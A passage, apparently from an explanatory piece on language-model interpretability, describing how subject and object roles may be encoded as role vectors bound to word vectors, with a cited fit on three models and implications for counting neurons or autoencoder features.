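Swapping the actor and the chef changes this sum, and the same few role vectors apply to every word. Zhang and McCoy fitted a version of this formula to three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, using simple sentences with 77 possible subjects and objects. It explained over 60 percent of the variance in the activations at the final full stop.

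If this account is right, the subject's identity would occupy 50 dimensions rather than a single direction when word vectors have 50 numbers, although the rule that creates those dimensions is simple. Counting neurons or autoencoder features could then make syntactic roles look widely spread even if the model represents them in an orderly way. It is still unknown whether this explains the large neuron counts for phrase chunks and CCG categories, because these studies of directions and features tested neither task.
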